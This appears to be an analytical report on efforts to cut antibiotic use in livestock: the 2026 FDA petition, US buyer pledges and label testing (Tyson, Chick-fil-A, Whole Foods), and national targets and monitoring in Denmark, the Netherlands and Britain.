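In June 2026, Farm Forward and 64 other groups petitioned the FDA to withdraw its approval of antibiotics for long courses, for use in animals without a diagnosed illness and for the "maintenance of weight gains". They also asked for targets for reducing antibiotic use in each kind of livestock, which the voluntary programme has never had. Campaigners had also petitioned the FDA in 2016, but it rejected that petition, citing the industry's voluntary measures. Martin Makary, who had criticised routine antibiotic use on farms before he became head of the FDA, resigned before the groups filed the 2026 petition.

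The petitioners argue that rising sales and 173 studies published since December 2013 have made the 2014 ruling out of date. The new evidence strengthens their case that voluntary measures are inadequate, but it may not win in court. The appeals judges held that the choice belonged to the FDA, whether or not it chose wisely, and did not hold that the voluntary programme worked. By October 21, 2026, the agency had not responded to the petition.

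## Pledges enforced by buyers: restaurants, meat companies and antibiotic-free labels

While the FDA was asking drug makers to change their labels, restaurant chains and meat companies were promising customers meat from animals raised with fewer or no antibiotics. A chain can enforce such a pledge by refusing to buy from suppliers that don't follow it. These pledges worked well for chicken until 2023, when some of the largest companies began to weaken them, but they have achieved much less for beef and pork.

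### How a promise reaches the farm

A restaurant chain usually owns no animals, so its suppliers have to carry out the pledge:

1. The chain writes a purchase specification that lists which drugs its suppliers may use.
2. The meat company puts matching rules into its contracts with farmers.
3. The farmer follows those rules and separates any animals that need a forbidden drug. The company then sells their meat without the claim.
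4. An auditor may check feed and treatment records.
5. If the package carries a claim, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), must approve the label.

In the chicken industry, the meat company controls most of these steps. According to *Patient Perspective*, a talk by a poultry veterinarian (Opengart, 2024), the company owns the birds, its veterinarians oversee medication and keep the treatment records, and its contracts require farmers to follow its programmes. This makes a pledge easier to carry out, but the company also holds most of the evidence on whether it kept the pledge.

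FSIS approves labels based on paperwork. Under the FSIS (2024) guideline, a company submits a description of its controls, a signed account of how the animals live, and a plan for separating treated animals. Inspectors then check that the slaughter plant has the right label records on file. The agency doesn't review the signs or websites shops use to promote the meat.

### What each label allows

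For FSIS, the labels "raised without antibiotics" and "no antibiotics ever" both mean that the animal never received antibiotics in its feed or water or by injection. Poultry companies must also disclose any use of antibiotics in eggs before they hatch.

The ban includes ionophores, a class of antibiotics that chicken farmers use mainly against coccidiosis, a disease caused by an intestinal parasite. Doctors don't give ionophores to people, so the claim "no antibiotics important to human medicine" allows them, even for healthy birds.

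| Claim | Antibiotics used only in animals | Medically important antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| No antibiotics ever, or raised without antibiotics | Never | Never |
| No antibiotics important to human medicine | Allowed | Never |
| No sub-therapeutic antibiotics | Only for illness | Only for illness |

The meat company Tyson Foods had trouble with the distinction long before its recent retreat. In May 2007 the USDA let it label chicken "raised without antibiotics", then withdrew its approval after reconsidering the ionophores in the feed. Two competitors, Perdue and Sanderson Farms, sued to stop the advertising campaign, and a court ordered Tyson to end it, according to AVMA's *Tyson must stop advertising chicken as raised without antibiotics* (2008). Competitors can enforce a label well because they lose customers to false claims and know how the industry works.

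The medical case for banning ionophores in livestock is weaker than the case for banning drugs that people also use. But a Dutch study of 20 bacterial samples from poultry found that genes for resistance to one ionophore tended to occur alongside genes for resistance to medically important antibiotics. Twenty samples are too few to show how common this is, but if bacteria often carry both, ionophores could favour bacteria that drugs used in people can't kill. The veterinary consultant Gail Hansen had long doubted any such link but said the study made her rethink, according to CIDRAP's *Tyson to drop 'No Antibiotics Ever' label from some chicken products*.

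### Which companies kept their promises

| Company | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McDonald's, chicken | 2015: no medically important antibiotics in US chicken within two years | Met in 2016 |
| McDonald's, beef | 2018: set reduction targets by the end of 2020 | Deadline missed |
| Chick-fil-A | 2014: no antibiotics ever within five years | Met in 2019, weakened in 2024 |
| Tyson, chicken | 2015: no medically important antibiotics by September 2017 | Went further in 2017, then weakened the stricter promise in 2023 |
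| Perdue | No antibiotics ever in its chicken | Reached in 2016 and kept when Tyson retreated |
| Panera | No antibiotics ever in its meat | Loosened for pork and turkey in 2024 |

McDonald's pledged to change the chicken it bought, but its beef pledge was only to set targets later, and it missed the deadline for setting them.

Chick-fil-A's February 2014 pledge strained its suppliers, according to Nation's Restaurant News' *Chick-fil-A shifts its antibiotics-free commitment*, but the company completed the change in 2019. In March 2024 it announced that it would move to "no antibiotics important to human medicine" that spring because it expected trouble finding enough chicken that met its standard, as WATTAgNet's *Chick-fil-A changes antibiotic use policy for chicken* reported.

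Tyson's 2023 decision to bring back ionophores in its chicken weakened its 2017 pledge but was consistent with its 2015 one. In 2015 the company said it expected to stop using antibiotics used in humans in its chicken by September 2017 but would keep ionophores. Its chief executive, Donnie Smith, added that it would not let chickens suffer, according to MPR News' *Tyson Foods to stop giving chickens antibiotics used by humans* (2015). In 2017 Tyson went further and eliminated all antibiotics from chicken sold under its own name.

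Tyson also cut back its antibiotic-free beef in July 2024. Gillespie (2025), in *Animal Agriculture and the Antibiotic Resistance Crisis*, a report for Farm Forward, suggests that Tyson changed course because the USDA had begun to test such claims. That is plausible for beef, since the USDA was testing cattle and had found antibiotics in Tyson's. It is less convincing for chicken, because Tyson announced that change less than three weeks after the USDA announced its cattle tests, and a company can hardly change how it feeds its flocks so quickly.

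Tyson produces about a fifth of American chicken, so its retreat probably made Chick-fil-A's pledge harder to keep. But a chain willing to pay more could presumably have persuaded some suppliers to keep to the stricter standard, so a supply shortage is partly a matter of price. Not all other chains have followed, and Restaurant Business described a growing divide between those that allow some antibiotics and those that don't.

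The pledges changed farming while they lasted. Chickens raised without any antibiotics ate 4 percent of American feed for broilers (meat chickens) around 2012 and 40 percent in 2017, according to The Poultry Site's *Rennier* (2018). The share of broilers given antibiotics in the hatchery fell from 90 percent in 2013 to less than 1 percent in 2024, according to the National Chicken Council's *USPOULTRY Releases Updated Report of Antibiotic Stewardship Within US Poultry Production* (2025).

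Federal rules also changed during those years, but they applied to every species, and antibiotic sales per kilogram of animal fell much further for chickens than for pigs or cattle. This is reasonable evidence that pressure from buyers reduced antibiotic use more than the federal rules alone would have, though chickens may also have been the easiest animals to raise without antibiotics.

### The producers' case for ionophores

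Producers argue that a ban on all antibiotics harms animals without protecting people. In its June 2023 position statement, Tyson said that "arbitrary reduction targets" were not in the best interest of animals, people or ecosystems, according to Food Processing's *Tyson Alters Antibiotics Strategy, Labeling* (2023). According to Opengart, Tyson expected ionophores to bring healthier birds, lower greenhouse gas emissions, less pressure on land and water, and affordable meat. If fewer birds die or grow slowly, a company needs less feed for the same amount of chicken.

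Tyson has a financial interest in this argument, but the disease problem is real. Hansen, who often criticises the industry, said the company had not found a suitable substitute for ionophores. Opengart also argues that producers should focus more on reducing the need for antibiotics than on reducing their use, because a year with more disease may require more treatment.

That is sensible advice for a veterinarian but a poor pledge, because an outsider can't easily measure whether a flock needs the drugs. The companies could have kept the stricter standard and sold chicken from flocks that needed ionophores as unlabeled meat. Tyson would then have had to pay to track two kinds of chicken.

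The benefit to people is also uncertain. A USDA study found similar levels of resistance in ground beef from cattle raised with and without antibiotics, according to CIDRAP's *Study finds resistance levels not lower in antibiotic-free burger meat* (2018). The researchers concluded that antibiotic use in American cattle had little or no effect on resistance in the animals' ordinary bacteria. But later tests found antibiotics in some cattle sold as untreated. If the study's samples included beef from such cattle, the comparison would have understated any difference.

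### Why chicken moved and beef did not

A chicken company usually controls its birds from hatchery to slaughterhouse, so it can change the feed, vaccines and barns itself. A beef calf may pass from a ranch to an auction, a second farm and a feedlot before a meat company buys it. Each owner can give it antibiotics, and the next owner has to trust the paperwork. Transport and mixing with other cattle also make calves ill, which gives feedlots a reason to medicate them.

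Cattle also live much longer. A broiler reaches slaughter weight in six or seven weeks, a pig in about six months and a beef animal in about a year and a half. If every animal had a 1 percent chance each month of needing an antibiotic, about 1.5 percent of chickens would need one over six weeks, compared with about 17 percent of cattle over 18 months (1 − 0.99¹⁸).

A treated steer is also worth far more than a treated chicken, and its owner has already paid for a year or more of special care. Feedlots that avoid antibiotics often use a less energy-rich diet, so their cattle grow more slowly. A burger chain buys only part of each animal, so the producer has to find other buyers willing to pay extra for the steaks and roasts, or charge the chain for the whole cost of the programme.

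Pork falls somewhere in between because many pig companies control their animals as closely as chicken companies do, but pigs live longer and often fall ill after weaning. Buyers' pledges have therefore had the most success with chickens, the animals given the least antibiotics. Even before the companies retreated, poultry accounted for only 2 percent of medically important antibiotic sales in 2022, according to CIDRAP's *Chick-Fil-A to modify its policy on antibiotic use*.

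### Testing cattle sold as untreated

*Policy reforms for antibiotic use claims in livestock* (Price, Rogers and Lo, 2022) reports urine tests on cattle in a "no antibiotics ever" programme at one slaughterhouse. The tests covered 699 animals from 312 lots (groups delivered together) over seven months and screened for 17 antibiotics commonly given in feed and water. Fourteen of the 33 feedlots supplied at least one animal that tested positive. Lots with a positive test contained about 15 percent of the cattle, according to CIDRAP's *Testing finds antibiotics in 'Raised Without Antibiotics' cattle*.

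The share of cattle that had received antibiotics could be lower or higher than the 15 percent that some later accounts imply. It could be lower because one positive animal counted against its whole lot, and higher because the researchers tested only about two animals from an average lot of 122. If a farmer had treated ten of the 122, two random tests would have missed all ten about 84 percent of the time. In 5 percent of lots every sample was positive, which suggests that someone medicated the feed or water for the whole group.

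One of the study's partners, Food In-Depth, supplied the rapid test and could gain from a testing requirement. But an outside laboratory confirmed residues in 24 of the 26 positive samples it rechecked. A bigger limitation is that all the cattle came through a single slaughterhouse.

The USDA's own study covered much more of the country. Inspectors took liver and kidney samples from 189 cattle intended for the "raised without antibiotics" market, at 79 plants in 34 states. Laboratories found antibiotics in 37 of the animals, or 20 percent, according to FSIS (2024). For a random sample of this size, the true figure would probably be between about 14 and 26 percent.

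Lehotay, Michlig and colleagues (2024), in *Antibiotic Residues in Cattle Reported to Be Raised Without Antibiotics*, confirmed the ionophore monensin in only 11 animals. At least 26 of the 37 animals that tested positive must therefore have had a medically important antibiotic in them, so even the weaker label would have been false for them.

A residue can't show who gave the drug or whether anyone meant to deceive. The tests could detect most of the drugs at one part per billion, so some traces might have come from contaminated feed. But an animal treated early in life may have no residue left at slaughter, so the tests would miss it.

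### A warning letter and a stronger recommendation

FSIS wrote to the plants that had positive results and advised them to find the cause, but did not publish their names. Farm Forward obtained the names in December 2024 through a freedom of information request. The names included Tyson, Cargill and JBS, three of the largest beef companies.

In August 2024 FSIS revised its guideline to say that it "strongly encourages" companies to test animals before slaughter or use a certifier that does, but it did not require either. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2024) warned that the agency would act against false claims and might consider random sampling or new rules. Johns Hopkins Center for Livable Future's *Guideline on Substantiating Animal-Raising or Environment-Related Labeling Claims* (2024), a letter to the agency, argued that it should make verification compulsory to protect honest producers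 as well as consumers.

Paperwork is not enough because farmers can gain by hiding treatment. Suppose a steer is worth $2,400 with the label and $2,000 without it. A farmer who treats it with antibiotics and admits this loses $400. If inspectors test two cattle in a lot of 122, a treated animal has a 1.6 percent chance of being tested, so a fine would have to exceed $24,400 to deter the farmer from hiding the treatment. But if one positive test removes the label from the whole lot, the farmer stands to lose $48,800, which exceeds that threshold.

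Price told CIDRAP that inspectors could test a few animals per lot cheaply and quickly enough to redirect them before sale. The researchers also proposed a fund to compensate farmers who have to treat sick animals. Without one, stricter testing could lead some farmers to leave sick animals untreated.

A retailer that promises antibiotic-free meat has an incentive not to test it, because a positive result could become evidence against the retailer. In 2022 shoppers sued Whole Foods, which promises "no antibiotics ever" for all its meat, after tests commissioned by Farm Forward found the antibiotic monensin in its beef. Their complaint quotes internal emails in which executives rejected testing because "the repercussions for having a positive result were beyond ridiculous". According to court filings, 13 of the 27 companies with positive USDA results supplied Whole Foods. These are one side's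 claims in a lawsuit.

Scorecards don't solve this problem. In 2018 *Chain Reaction*, a scorecard by a coalition of campaign groups, gave 22 of 25 large American burger chains an F for their beef policies and an A only to Shake Shack and BurgerFi. Such grades can shame a chain into adopting a policy, but they are based on published policies and companies' survey answers, so a chain can earn a good grade even if its suppliers break the rules. The investor network FAIRR also ranks meat producers largely on what they disclose.

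### Did weaker pledges raise chicken sales in 2024?

Sales of medically important antibiotics for chickens rose 79 percent in 2024, after falling in the two previous years, according to EWG's *Sharp rise in livestock antibiotic use threatens life-saving medications*. Sentient Media's *Sales of Antibiotics for Farm Animals Jumped 16%, FDA Data Shows* reported that Steven Roach of the Food Animal Concerns Trust suggested companies' retreats from their pledges may have contributed. The timing is consistent with his suggestion, since Tyson planned to complete its change by the end of 2023 and Chick-fil-A began its own in spring 2024.

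The direct link is weak, however, because the 79 percent figure leaves out ionophores. Both companies still promised not to use medically important antibiotics, so the switch by itself could not have raised the figure unless suppliers also broke the new promise. Bringing back ionophores might even have reduced the need for other antibiotics, because they control coccidiosis, which can leave chickens prone to bacterial gut disease.

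The retreats could still have had an indirect effect if other producers took them as a sign that buyers cared less about antibiotics. Some of those producers may have dropped their claims altogether, which would leave their veterinarians free to use any approved drug.

Disease is the main alternative explanation for the sales. PoultryMed's *US Poultry* summarises voluntary industry data covering more than 87 percent of American broiler production, and cites avian metapneumovirus and gangrenous dermatitis, a bacterial skin disease. Hatchery use of antibiotics stayed below 1 percent in 2024, so routine medication of chicks had not returned. That fits the treatment of sick flocks better than a general retreat from limiting antibiotics. But the industry chose what to share, and Hansen told Sentient Media that she had seen no rise in bacterial disease that would explain the sales.

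The percentage also makes the increase look larger than it was. Chickens accounted for about 4 percent of the 7.1 million kilograms of antibiotics sold for all farm animals in 2024, or roughly 280,000 kilograms, up from about 160,000 the year before. Because sales started so low, a few large companies treating a few bad outbreaks could have caused much of the rise. Sales also rose 16 percent for cattle and 13 percent for pigs, according to Food Animal Concerns Trust's *Use of antibiotics in the U.S. Meat Industry Skyrocketed Last Year*, although far fewer beef and pork companies had made pledges that they could weaken.

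The FDA's figures can't settle the question because the agency, by law, does not name the drug companies behind the sales, and its reports don't show which meat companies bought the drugs. A better test would compare antibiotic use per bird before and after 2023 at companies that weakened their pledges and at companies that kept them, such as Perdue. The industry's voluntary survey may already include much of this data, but the companies would have to agree to publish it under their names.

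## National targets with law behind them: livestock antibiotics in Denmark, the Netherlands and Britain

In Denmark and the Netherlands, an authority can look up how many antibiotics a particular farm used last year, which nobody in the American government can do. Denmark, the Netherlands and Britain have each cut antibiotic use in livestock by more than half since its peak, but they divided the work between industry and the state differently. Danish farmers stopped using antibiotics to promote growth largely on their own initiative, and the state later set limits for each pig farm. The Dutch government decided how large the cuts had to be and left farmers, vets and a new independent authority to work out how to make them. In Britain, each branch of farming set its own targets while the government tracked antibiotic sales.

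### How Denmark ended growth promotion

Until the mid-1990s Danish vets earned much of their income by selling the drugs they prescribed. In 1995 the government limited their profit on these sales to roughly 5 to 10 percent. If a vet had been keeping 30 percent of a 1,000-kroner sale, for example, advising the farmer to fix the ventilation instead would have cost the vet 300 kroner. With a 5 percent margin, it would cost only 50. The government tightened the rules on preventive prescribing at about the same time, so the limit on profits can't explain all of the sharp fall in treatment that followed.

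Growth promoters were a separate problem because farmers bought them in feed without going through a vet. Denmark banned one, avoparcin, in 1995, after researchers linked it to bacteria that resist vancomycin, a drug hospitals keep for serious infections. It banned a second, virginiamycin, in January 1998. Within weeks the cattle and chicken industries agreed to stop using all growth promoters, and pig farmers agreed to stop for pigs over 35 kilograms. By the end of 1999 pig farmers had stopped for younger pigs too. The halt was voluntary, but two bans in three years gave farmers good reason to expect more, and a tax on growth promoters made it less profitable to keep using them. The EU did not ban growth promoters until 2006.

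| Antibiotics used in Danish animals (tonnes, approximate) | 1994 | 1996 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth promotion | 116 | 106 | 0 |
| Treatment | 90 | 48 | 94 |
| Total | 206 | 154 | 94 |

Critics of the halt to growth promoters note that antibiotic use for treatment roughly doubled between 1996 and 2001, while defenders note that total use fell by 54 percent between 1994 and 2001. Both are right, but they start from different years. Counting from 1996, the last low point before the halt, farmers gave up 106 tonnes of growth promoters and added 46 tonnes of antibiotics for treatment, which offset a little over 40 percent of the reduction. The added drugs also matter more for human health, because treatment relies heavily on classes that doctors use.

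In 2002, a World Health Organization panel reviewed the halt and found that the extra treatment was mostly for diarrhoea in newly weaned pigs. It put the cost to pig farmers at about one euro per pig, or 1 percent of production costs, and found no net cost for chicken farmers, who saved as much on growth promoters as they lost on feed.

Pig production did not suffer for long. *Changes in the use of antimicrobials and the effects on productivity of swine farms in Denmark* (Aarestrup, Jensen and colleagues, 2010) found that between 1992 and 2008, antibiotic use fell from 100.4 to 48.9 milligrams per kilogram of pig produced, while annual production rose from 18.4 million to 27.1 million pigs. Young pigs gained weight faster in 2008 than in 1992 and died at a similar rate. Better breeding and feed probably explain the growth, so the figures show only that farmers could expand without the growth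 promoters, not that antibiotics had been useless.

The clearest benefit was in resistance. Aarestrup and colleagues (2001) tested enterococci, a common type of gut bacteria. Among those from chickens, the share resistant to vancomycin's family of drugs fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 6 percent in 2000. In pigs, the share stayed at about 20 percent for two years after the avoparcin ban and fell to 6 percent only after farmers also cut back on tylosin. The bacteria carried the genes for resistance to both drugs together, which shows that banning one drug can achieve little while farmers keep using another.

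### The yellow card

Since 2000, Denmark's VetStat database has recorded the antibiotics that pharmacies, feed mills and vets supply for farm animals, along with the farm, species, age group and reason for treatment.

VetStat showed use climbing again, to about 130 tonnes in 2009, partly because farmers were raising more pigs. In 2010 the Danish food authority responded with the "yellow card", which sets a limit on antibiotic use for every pig farm:

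1. The authority converts a farm's purchases into standard daily doses and averages them over nine months.
2. A farm that exceeds the limit gets a yellow card, and has nine months to get back below it. It pays for the extra supervision.
3. If it fails, it must pay for advice from a second vet.
4. If it still fails, the authority can issue a red card, which forces the farmer to keep fewer pigs in the same space.

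The first limits were 28 doses a day per 100 weaned pigs and 8 per 100 pigs being fattened. For example, a farm with 2,000 weaned pigs that used 180,000 doses in nine months (270 days) would average 33 doses a day per 100 pigs. To meet the limit, it would have to cut its use by 16 percent, to 151,200 doses.

These limits were about twice the average use, so most farms could have ignored them. But use began to fall soon after the government announced the scheme, before the authority had sent the first cards, and by 2011 the national total was down to about 107 tonnes. Farmers knew that the authority already had their figures, so the chance of detection was close to 100 percent. In Becker's model, even a modest penalty can work when detection is that likely, and these farmers risked a heavier one, an order to keep fewer pigs.

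A count of doses treats all drugs alike, so in 2016 the authority began to weight doses by drug. A dose of a drug that is critical for people, such as a fluoroquinolone, now counts as ten doses. A farmer close to the limit would risk exceeding it by using one of these drugs.

### The shocks behind the Dutch targets

Dutch farmers were among Europe's heaviest users of antibiotics, even though Dutch doctors prescribed fewer than doctors almost anywhere else in Europe. When the EU banned antibiotics as growth promoters in 2006, Dutch sales for treating animals rose, reaching a peak of about 565 tonnes in 2007. Nunan (2026), in *Is Europe losing its focus on reducing farm antibiotic use?*, writes that farmers in many European countries made the same shift, replacing growth promoters with drugs to prevent disease because they kept their animals in the same conditions. Nunan campaigns for lower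 use, but the Dutch figures fit this account.

Several scares then made farm antibiotics a political problem. Around 2005 researchers found a strain of MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics, in Dutch pigs and pig farmers, and hospitals began to isolate pig farmers on admission. Later studies found that most of the chicken in Dutch shops carried bacteria that can break down important antibiotics. Between 2007 and 2010 Q fever spread from goat farms and made thousands of people ill. The government reacted slowly, and although Q fever is unrelated to antibiotic resistance, the outbreak left politicians much less willing to trust livestock farmers to protect public health.

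The government demanded that antibiotic sales fall 20 percent from 2009 levels by 2011 and 50 percent by 2013, and later added a target of 70 percent by 2015. It set the overall targets and left the industry to work out how to meet them. It was also considering whether to stop vets selling drugs altogether, a threat they took seriously.

### How the Dutch authority compares farms

The Netherlands Veterinary Medicines Institute, or SDa, is an independent agency set up in 2010. Farms report their use through databases run by the livestock sectors, and SDa's experts set the benchmarks. The basic figure is the number of days in a year on which the average animal on a farm could have received a standard dose:

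days of treatment = (antibiotic used ÷ standard daily dose per kilogram) ÷ total weight of the animals normally present.

A hypothetical farm normally has 50,000 broilers, which count as 1 kilogram each. Over a year it uses 15 kilograms of an antibiotic with a standard dose of 20 milligrams per kilogram a day. That is 15,000,000 milligrams, enough to treat 750,000 kilograms of chicken for one day (15,000,000 ÷ 20). Dividing by the farm's 50,000 kilograms gives 15 days of treatment. If the benchmark is 10 days, the farm has to cut its use by a third, to 10 kilograms of the drug.

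Counting days prevents a farm from meeting a target merely by switching to a drug given in smaller doses. If the farm switched to a drug with a standard dose of 10 milligrams, it would need only 7.5 kilograms to treat its birds as often as before. Its purchases by weight would fall by half, but its score would still be 15 days.

The method undercounts treatment of very young animals. If the farm treated 50,000 chicks weighing 100 grams each for five days, it would use 0.5 kilograms of the original drug, which counts as half a day of treatment. Farmers who medicate chicks therefore look better than those who medicate older birds for the same number of days.

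SDa also benchmarks vets by how often the farms they look after have high antibiotic use. This makes it harder for a vet to keep clients by prescribing whatever they ask for. Each farm must have a contract with a single vet, so a farmer can't easily go to another one for a prescription.

SDa itself cannot punish anyone. A farm above the benchmark has to draw up an improvement plan with its vet, and the industry's quality schemes can withhold the certificate that slaughterhouses and dairies ask for. Some farms have remained above the benchmark despite these sanctions. In Wageningen University & Research's *We aim to reduce the number of structural high volume users*, SDa's leaders recall farms that used to give their animals antibiotics almost daily. When the article was published, the heaviest users among poultry farmers were down to 25 to 35 days a year, still above the benchmark of 10.

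### Two Dutch targets met and one missed

*Trends in veterinary antibiotic use in the Netherlands 2005-2011* (Bondt, Puister-Jansen and colleagues, 2012) reports that Dutch sales of veterinary antibiotics fell from 495 tonnes in 2009 to 338 tonnes in 2011. This was a cut of almost 32 percent, and the government had asked for 20 percent. Use fell in all five livestock sectors examined.

| Year | Sales (tonnes) | Cut since 2009 | Target |
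|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 495 | | |
| 2011 | 338 | 32% | 20% |
| 2013 | about 209 | 58% | 50% |
| 2015 | about 206 | 58% | 70% |
| 2017 | about 181 | 63% | |
| 2019 | about 150 | 70% | |
| 2021 | about 145 | 71% | |
| 2022 | about 112 | 77% | |
| 2023 | 117 | 76% | |

The country missed its third target, which is easy to overlook because it did eventually reach the 70 percent cut, about four years late. Sales hardly changed between 2013 and 2015. The government did not abandon the target or change the baseline, and yearly figures kept coming out, so anyone could see the miss. Many corporate climate targets for 2020 disappeared when companies fell behind on them.

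Later reductions varied by sector. In 2021, antibiotic use fell by 31.7 percent on broiler farms and 13.7 percent on pig farms, according to SDa's *Usage of antibiotics in agricultural livestock in the Netherlands in 2021* (2022). By 2023, use was stable in most sectors, though turkey farms cut theirs by another 34.2 percent, according to SDa's *Usage of antibiotics in agricultural livestock in the Netherlands in 2023* (2024).

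### Britain lets each sector set its own target

In 2014 the British government commissioned the economist Jim O'Neill to review antimicrobial resistance. The review proposed that each livestock sector should have its own targets for antibiotic use, and in spring 2016 an industry alliance, Responsible Use of Medicines in Agriculture (RUMA), formed a Targets Task Force to write them, according to Global Cause. Vets and farmers from each sector proposed what they thought they could achieve, and the first targets came out in 2017. A second set followed in 2020 and a third, for 2025 to 2029, in November 2025. A board that oversees the government's action plan endorsed the third set, according to RUMA Agriculture.

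Letting an industry choose its own target invites it to choose an easy one, as German industry seems to have done with energy in 1996. Britain had some protection against this because the government adopted a national target in 2016. The target was 50 milligrams of antibiotics per kilogram of livestock by 2018, down from 62 in 2014 on the measure it then used. Sales had already fallen to 45 by the end of 2016, which was a success but also suggests that the target was not very demanding.

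Ministers could check the result against sales data, because the law has required drug companies since 2005 to report how much they sell for use in animals. Under the tobacco agreements, by contrast, half the monitoring committee came from the industry.

Reporting which animals received the drugs is still voluntary. Sector bodies such as the British Poultry Council collect the figures and pass them to the government's regulator, the Veterinary Medicines Directorate. But farm assurance schemes make it hard for many farmers to opt out. Red Tractor, the largest scheme, requires pig farmers to record their antibiotic use in a shared database and restricts the drugs most important to people. Most supermarkets want assured pork and chicken, so a farmer who leaves the scheme loses the main buyers. Some retailers set further rules for their own suppliers. The pig figures now cover 98 percent of production.

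Cattle and sheep farmers face much weaker pressure of this kind, and the data reflect this. The sector figures in *UK-VARSS 2024 Highlights*, the regulator's summary for that year, add up to about 90 tonnes for pigs, poultry, gamebirds and fish, while companies sold 194 tonnes for all animals. More than half of the antibiotics therefore went to cattle, sheep, horses and pets, or to animals on farms that did not report. The national total shows that sales fell, but not how use changed on a typical cattle farm.

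The industry has promised to fill this gap. RCVS Knowledge's *Major collaborative initiative launched to tackle challenge* describes a plan to publish a roadmap for cattle and sheep in autumn 2026, and FarmingUK's *New antibiotic reporting plan aims to prove low use on sheep farms* (2026) reported in October on a proposed national reporting system. The second headline suggests that sheep farmers expect the data to show low use. They may be right, but these plans come nearly ten years after the first targets.

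### What British sales and resistance show

The regulator recently changed how it estimates the weight of the country's animals, so the figures below are lower than older ones for the same years, but the trend is the same. Figures up to 2024 come from the regulator's summary, and those for 2025 from EconoTimes' *UK Food-Producing Animal Antibiotic Sales Rise 2%, Still 56% Below 2014* (2026).

| Year | Sales for food animals (mg/kg) | Use in pigs (mg/kg) |
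|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 36.0 | |
| 2015 | 32.5 | 159.9 |
| 2016 | 22.9 | 105.8 |
| 2017 | 19.3 | 78.6 |
| 2018 | 17.9 | 63.9 |
| 2019 | 18.7 | 64.2 |
| 2020 | 18.7 | 61.0 |
| 2021 | 17.4 | 50.7 |
| 2022 | 15.7 | 41.5 |
| 2023 | 15.9 | 49.2 |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 50.0 |
| 2025 | 15.9 | 44.8 |

Antibiotic sales fell by 56 percent between 2014 and 2025. About two thirds of that decline had happened by the end of 2016, before the task force published any targets. The targets can't have caused that early decline, but the review, the prospect of targets and the poultry industry's earlier programme may have. After 2017 the targets probably did more to keep sales from rising again than to start the decline.

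The early pig figures are also somewhat uncertain, because fewer farms reported in 2015 than do now, and those farms may not have been typical. But total sales fell steeply in the same years, which would be hard to explain if pig farmers had not cut their use.

Resistance fell too. The share of *E. coli* samples from healthy pigs and poultry that resisted three or more classes of antibiotic dropped from 57 percent in 2014–15 to 27 percent in 2023–24. The share susceptible to every antibiotic tested rose from 18 to 43 percent, then fell to 36 percent in 2023–24 because resistance had increased in broilers.

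Even when a sector fully keeps its pledge on drug use, resistance does not always fall. Among *Campylobacter* bacteria from broilers, resistance to ciprofloxacin rose from 44 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2024, although chicken farmers had almost stopped using drugs of that class. Resistance can persist long after farmers stop using a drug if it does the bacteria little harm, or if resistant bacteria spread between flocks.

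### What the law came to require

For a long time the law required less than the best farmers already did. New EU rules took effect in January 2022, after most of the Dutch and Danish reductions, and forbid using antibiotics routinely or to make up for poor hygiene or husbandry. Farmers may give antibiotics to prevent disease only in exceptional cases, and only to an individual animal, not a group. Governments must also collect figures on antibiotic use in each species.

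Britain had left the EU by then and passed its own version in 2024. The 2024 law also bans routine use, but it still lets vets prescribe antibiotics for a whole group of healthy animals in exceptional circumstances. British farmers had known since 2014 that the EU was planning stricter rules, which gave them a reason to act early.

Nunan says there is little evidence that countries are applying the EU rules properly. Enforcement is difficult because an inspector who finds medicated feed in a crowded barn has to show that the farmer was using it to compensate for the crowding. A limit on days of treatment is much easier to enforce.

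| | Denmark | Netherlands | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the target | Industry for the 1998–99 halt; the state for farm limits from 2010 | Government for the national cuts; SDa for farm benchmarks | Each sector, plus a national government target |
| Who measured | The state, from records of supply to each farm | SDa, from farm records; drug sales as a check | Drug companies by law; sector bodies for each species |
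| What followed failure | Fees, a second vet, then an order to keep fewer pigs | An improvement plan; possible loss of a quality certificate | No official penalty; possible loss of assured status for breaking scheme rules |
| Size of cut | 54% by weight, 1994–2001 | 76% by weight, 2009–2023 | 56% per kg of animal, 2014–2025 |

### Other explanations for the decline

The percentages in the last row are a poor way to rank the three systems, because the countries started from very different levels. In 2010 Dutch farmers bought about 146 milligrams of antibiotics per kilogram of livestock on the measure then in use, British farmers about 68 and Danish farmers about 47. Denmark had already made its largest cuts, and countries that use more antibiotics can usually find more treatment that does no good and can be stopped.

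High starting levels explain only part of the cuts, though. British turkey farmers started at 108 milligrams per kilogram in 2014 and had cut their use by 82 percent by 2024, but broiler farmers, who started at only 20, cut theirs by 77 percent.

EU law doesn't explain much of the Dutch decline either. The ban on using antibiotics to promote growth applied across the EU from 2006, and Dutch sales rose afterwards. But antibiotic use was falling across much of Europe. In the 25 countries with continuous records, sales per kilogram of livestock fell by about 53 percent between 2011 and 2022, while Dutch sales by weight fell by about 67 percent. The two measures differ slightly, and several of those countries had national programmes, so the average doesn't show what would have happened without a policy. Still, the comparison suggests that the Dutch system was responsible for only part of the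 decline.

Agreement was easier in concentrated industries. One cooperative slaughters most Danish pigs, and a few companies produce most British chicken, so a handful of people could commit a whole sector. Britain's many thousands of sheep and cattle farmers have been the slowest to produce data. Large companies can change quickly once they have a reason to, but American pork is concentrated too, and antibiotic sales for pigs there rose by a third between 2017 and 2023.

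The evidence suggests that farmers did not switch to stronger drugs that weigh less, at least among the drugs that matter most to people. Such a switch would make a fall in tonnes misleading. Dutch sales of the newest cephalosporins fell by 99.9 percent between 2011 and 2020 and sales of fluoroquinolones fell by 90 percent, compared with 69.2 percent for tetracyclines, the best-selling class, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Sales trends (mg/PCU) of antimicrobial VMPs for food-producing animals* (2021). British sales of the most critical drugs fell by 84 percent between 2014 and 2024, more than sales overall.

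Some farmers have switched among the older drugs. British pig farmers used 2 milligrams per kilogram of aminoglycosides in 2015 and 6.8 in 2024, and resistance to one of them, neomycin, rose from 3.9 to 14 percent of *E. coli* from sick pigs between 2014 and 2024. Danish farmers also turned to neomycin after losing zinc oxide, which they had used for years in large doses to control diarrhoea in weaned pigs. The EU ended this use in 2022 because zinc pollutes soil and can itself favour resistant bacteria. Denmark's low antibiotic use had depended partly on zinc oxide, which is not an antibiotic and so was not counted in the antibiotic figures.

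### Where the decline has stopped

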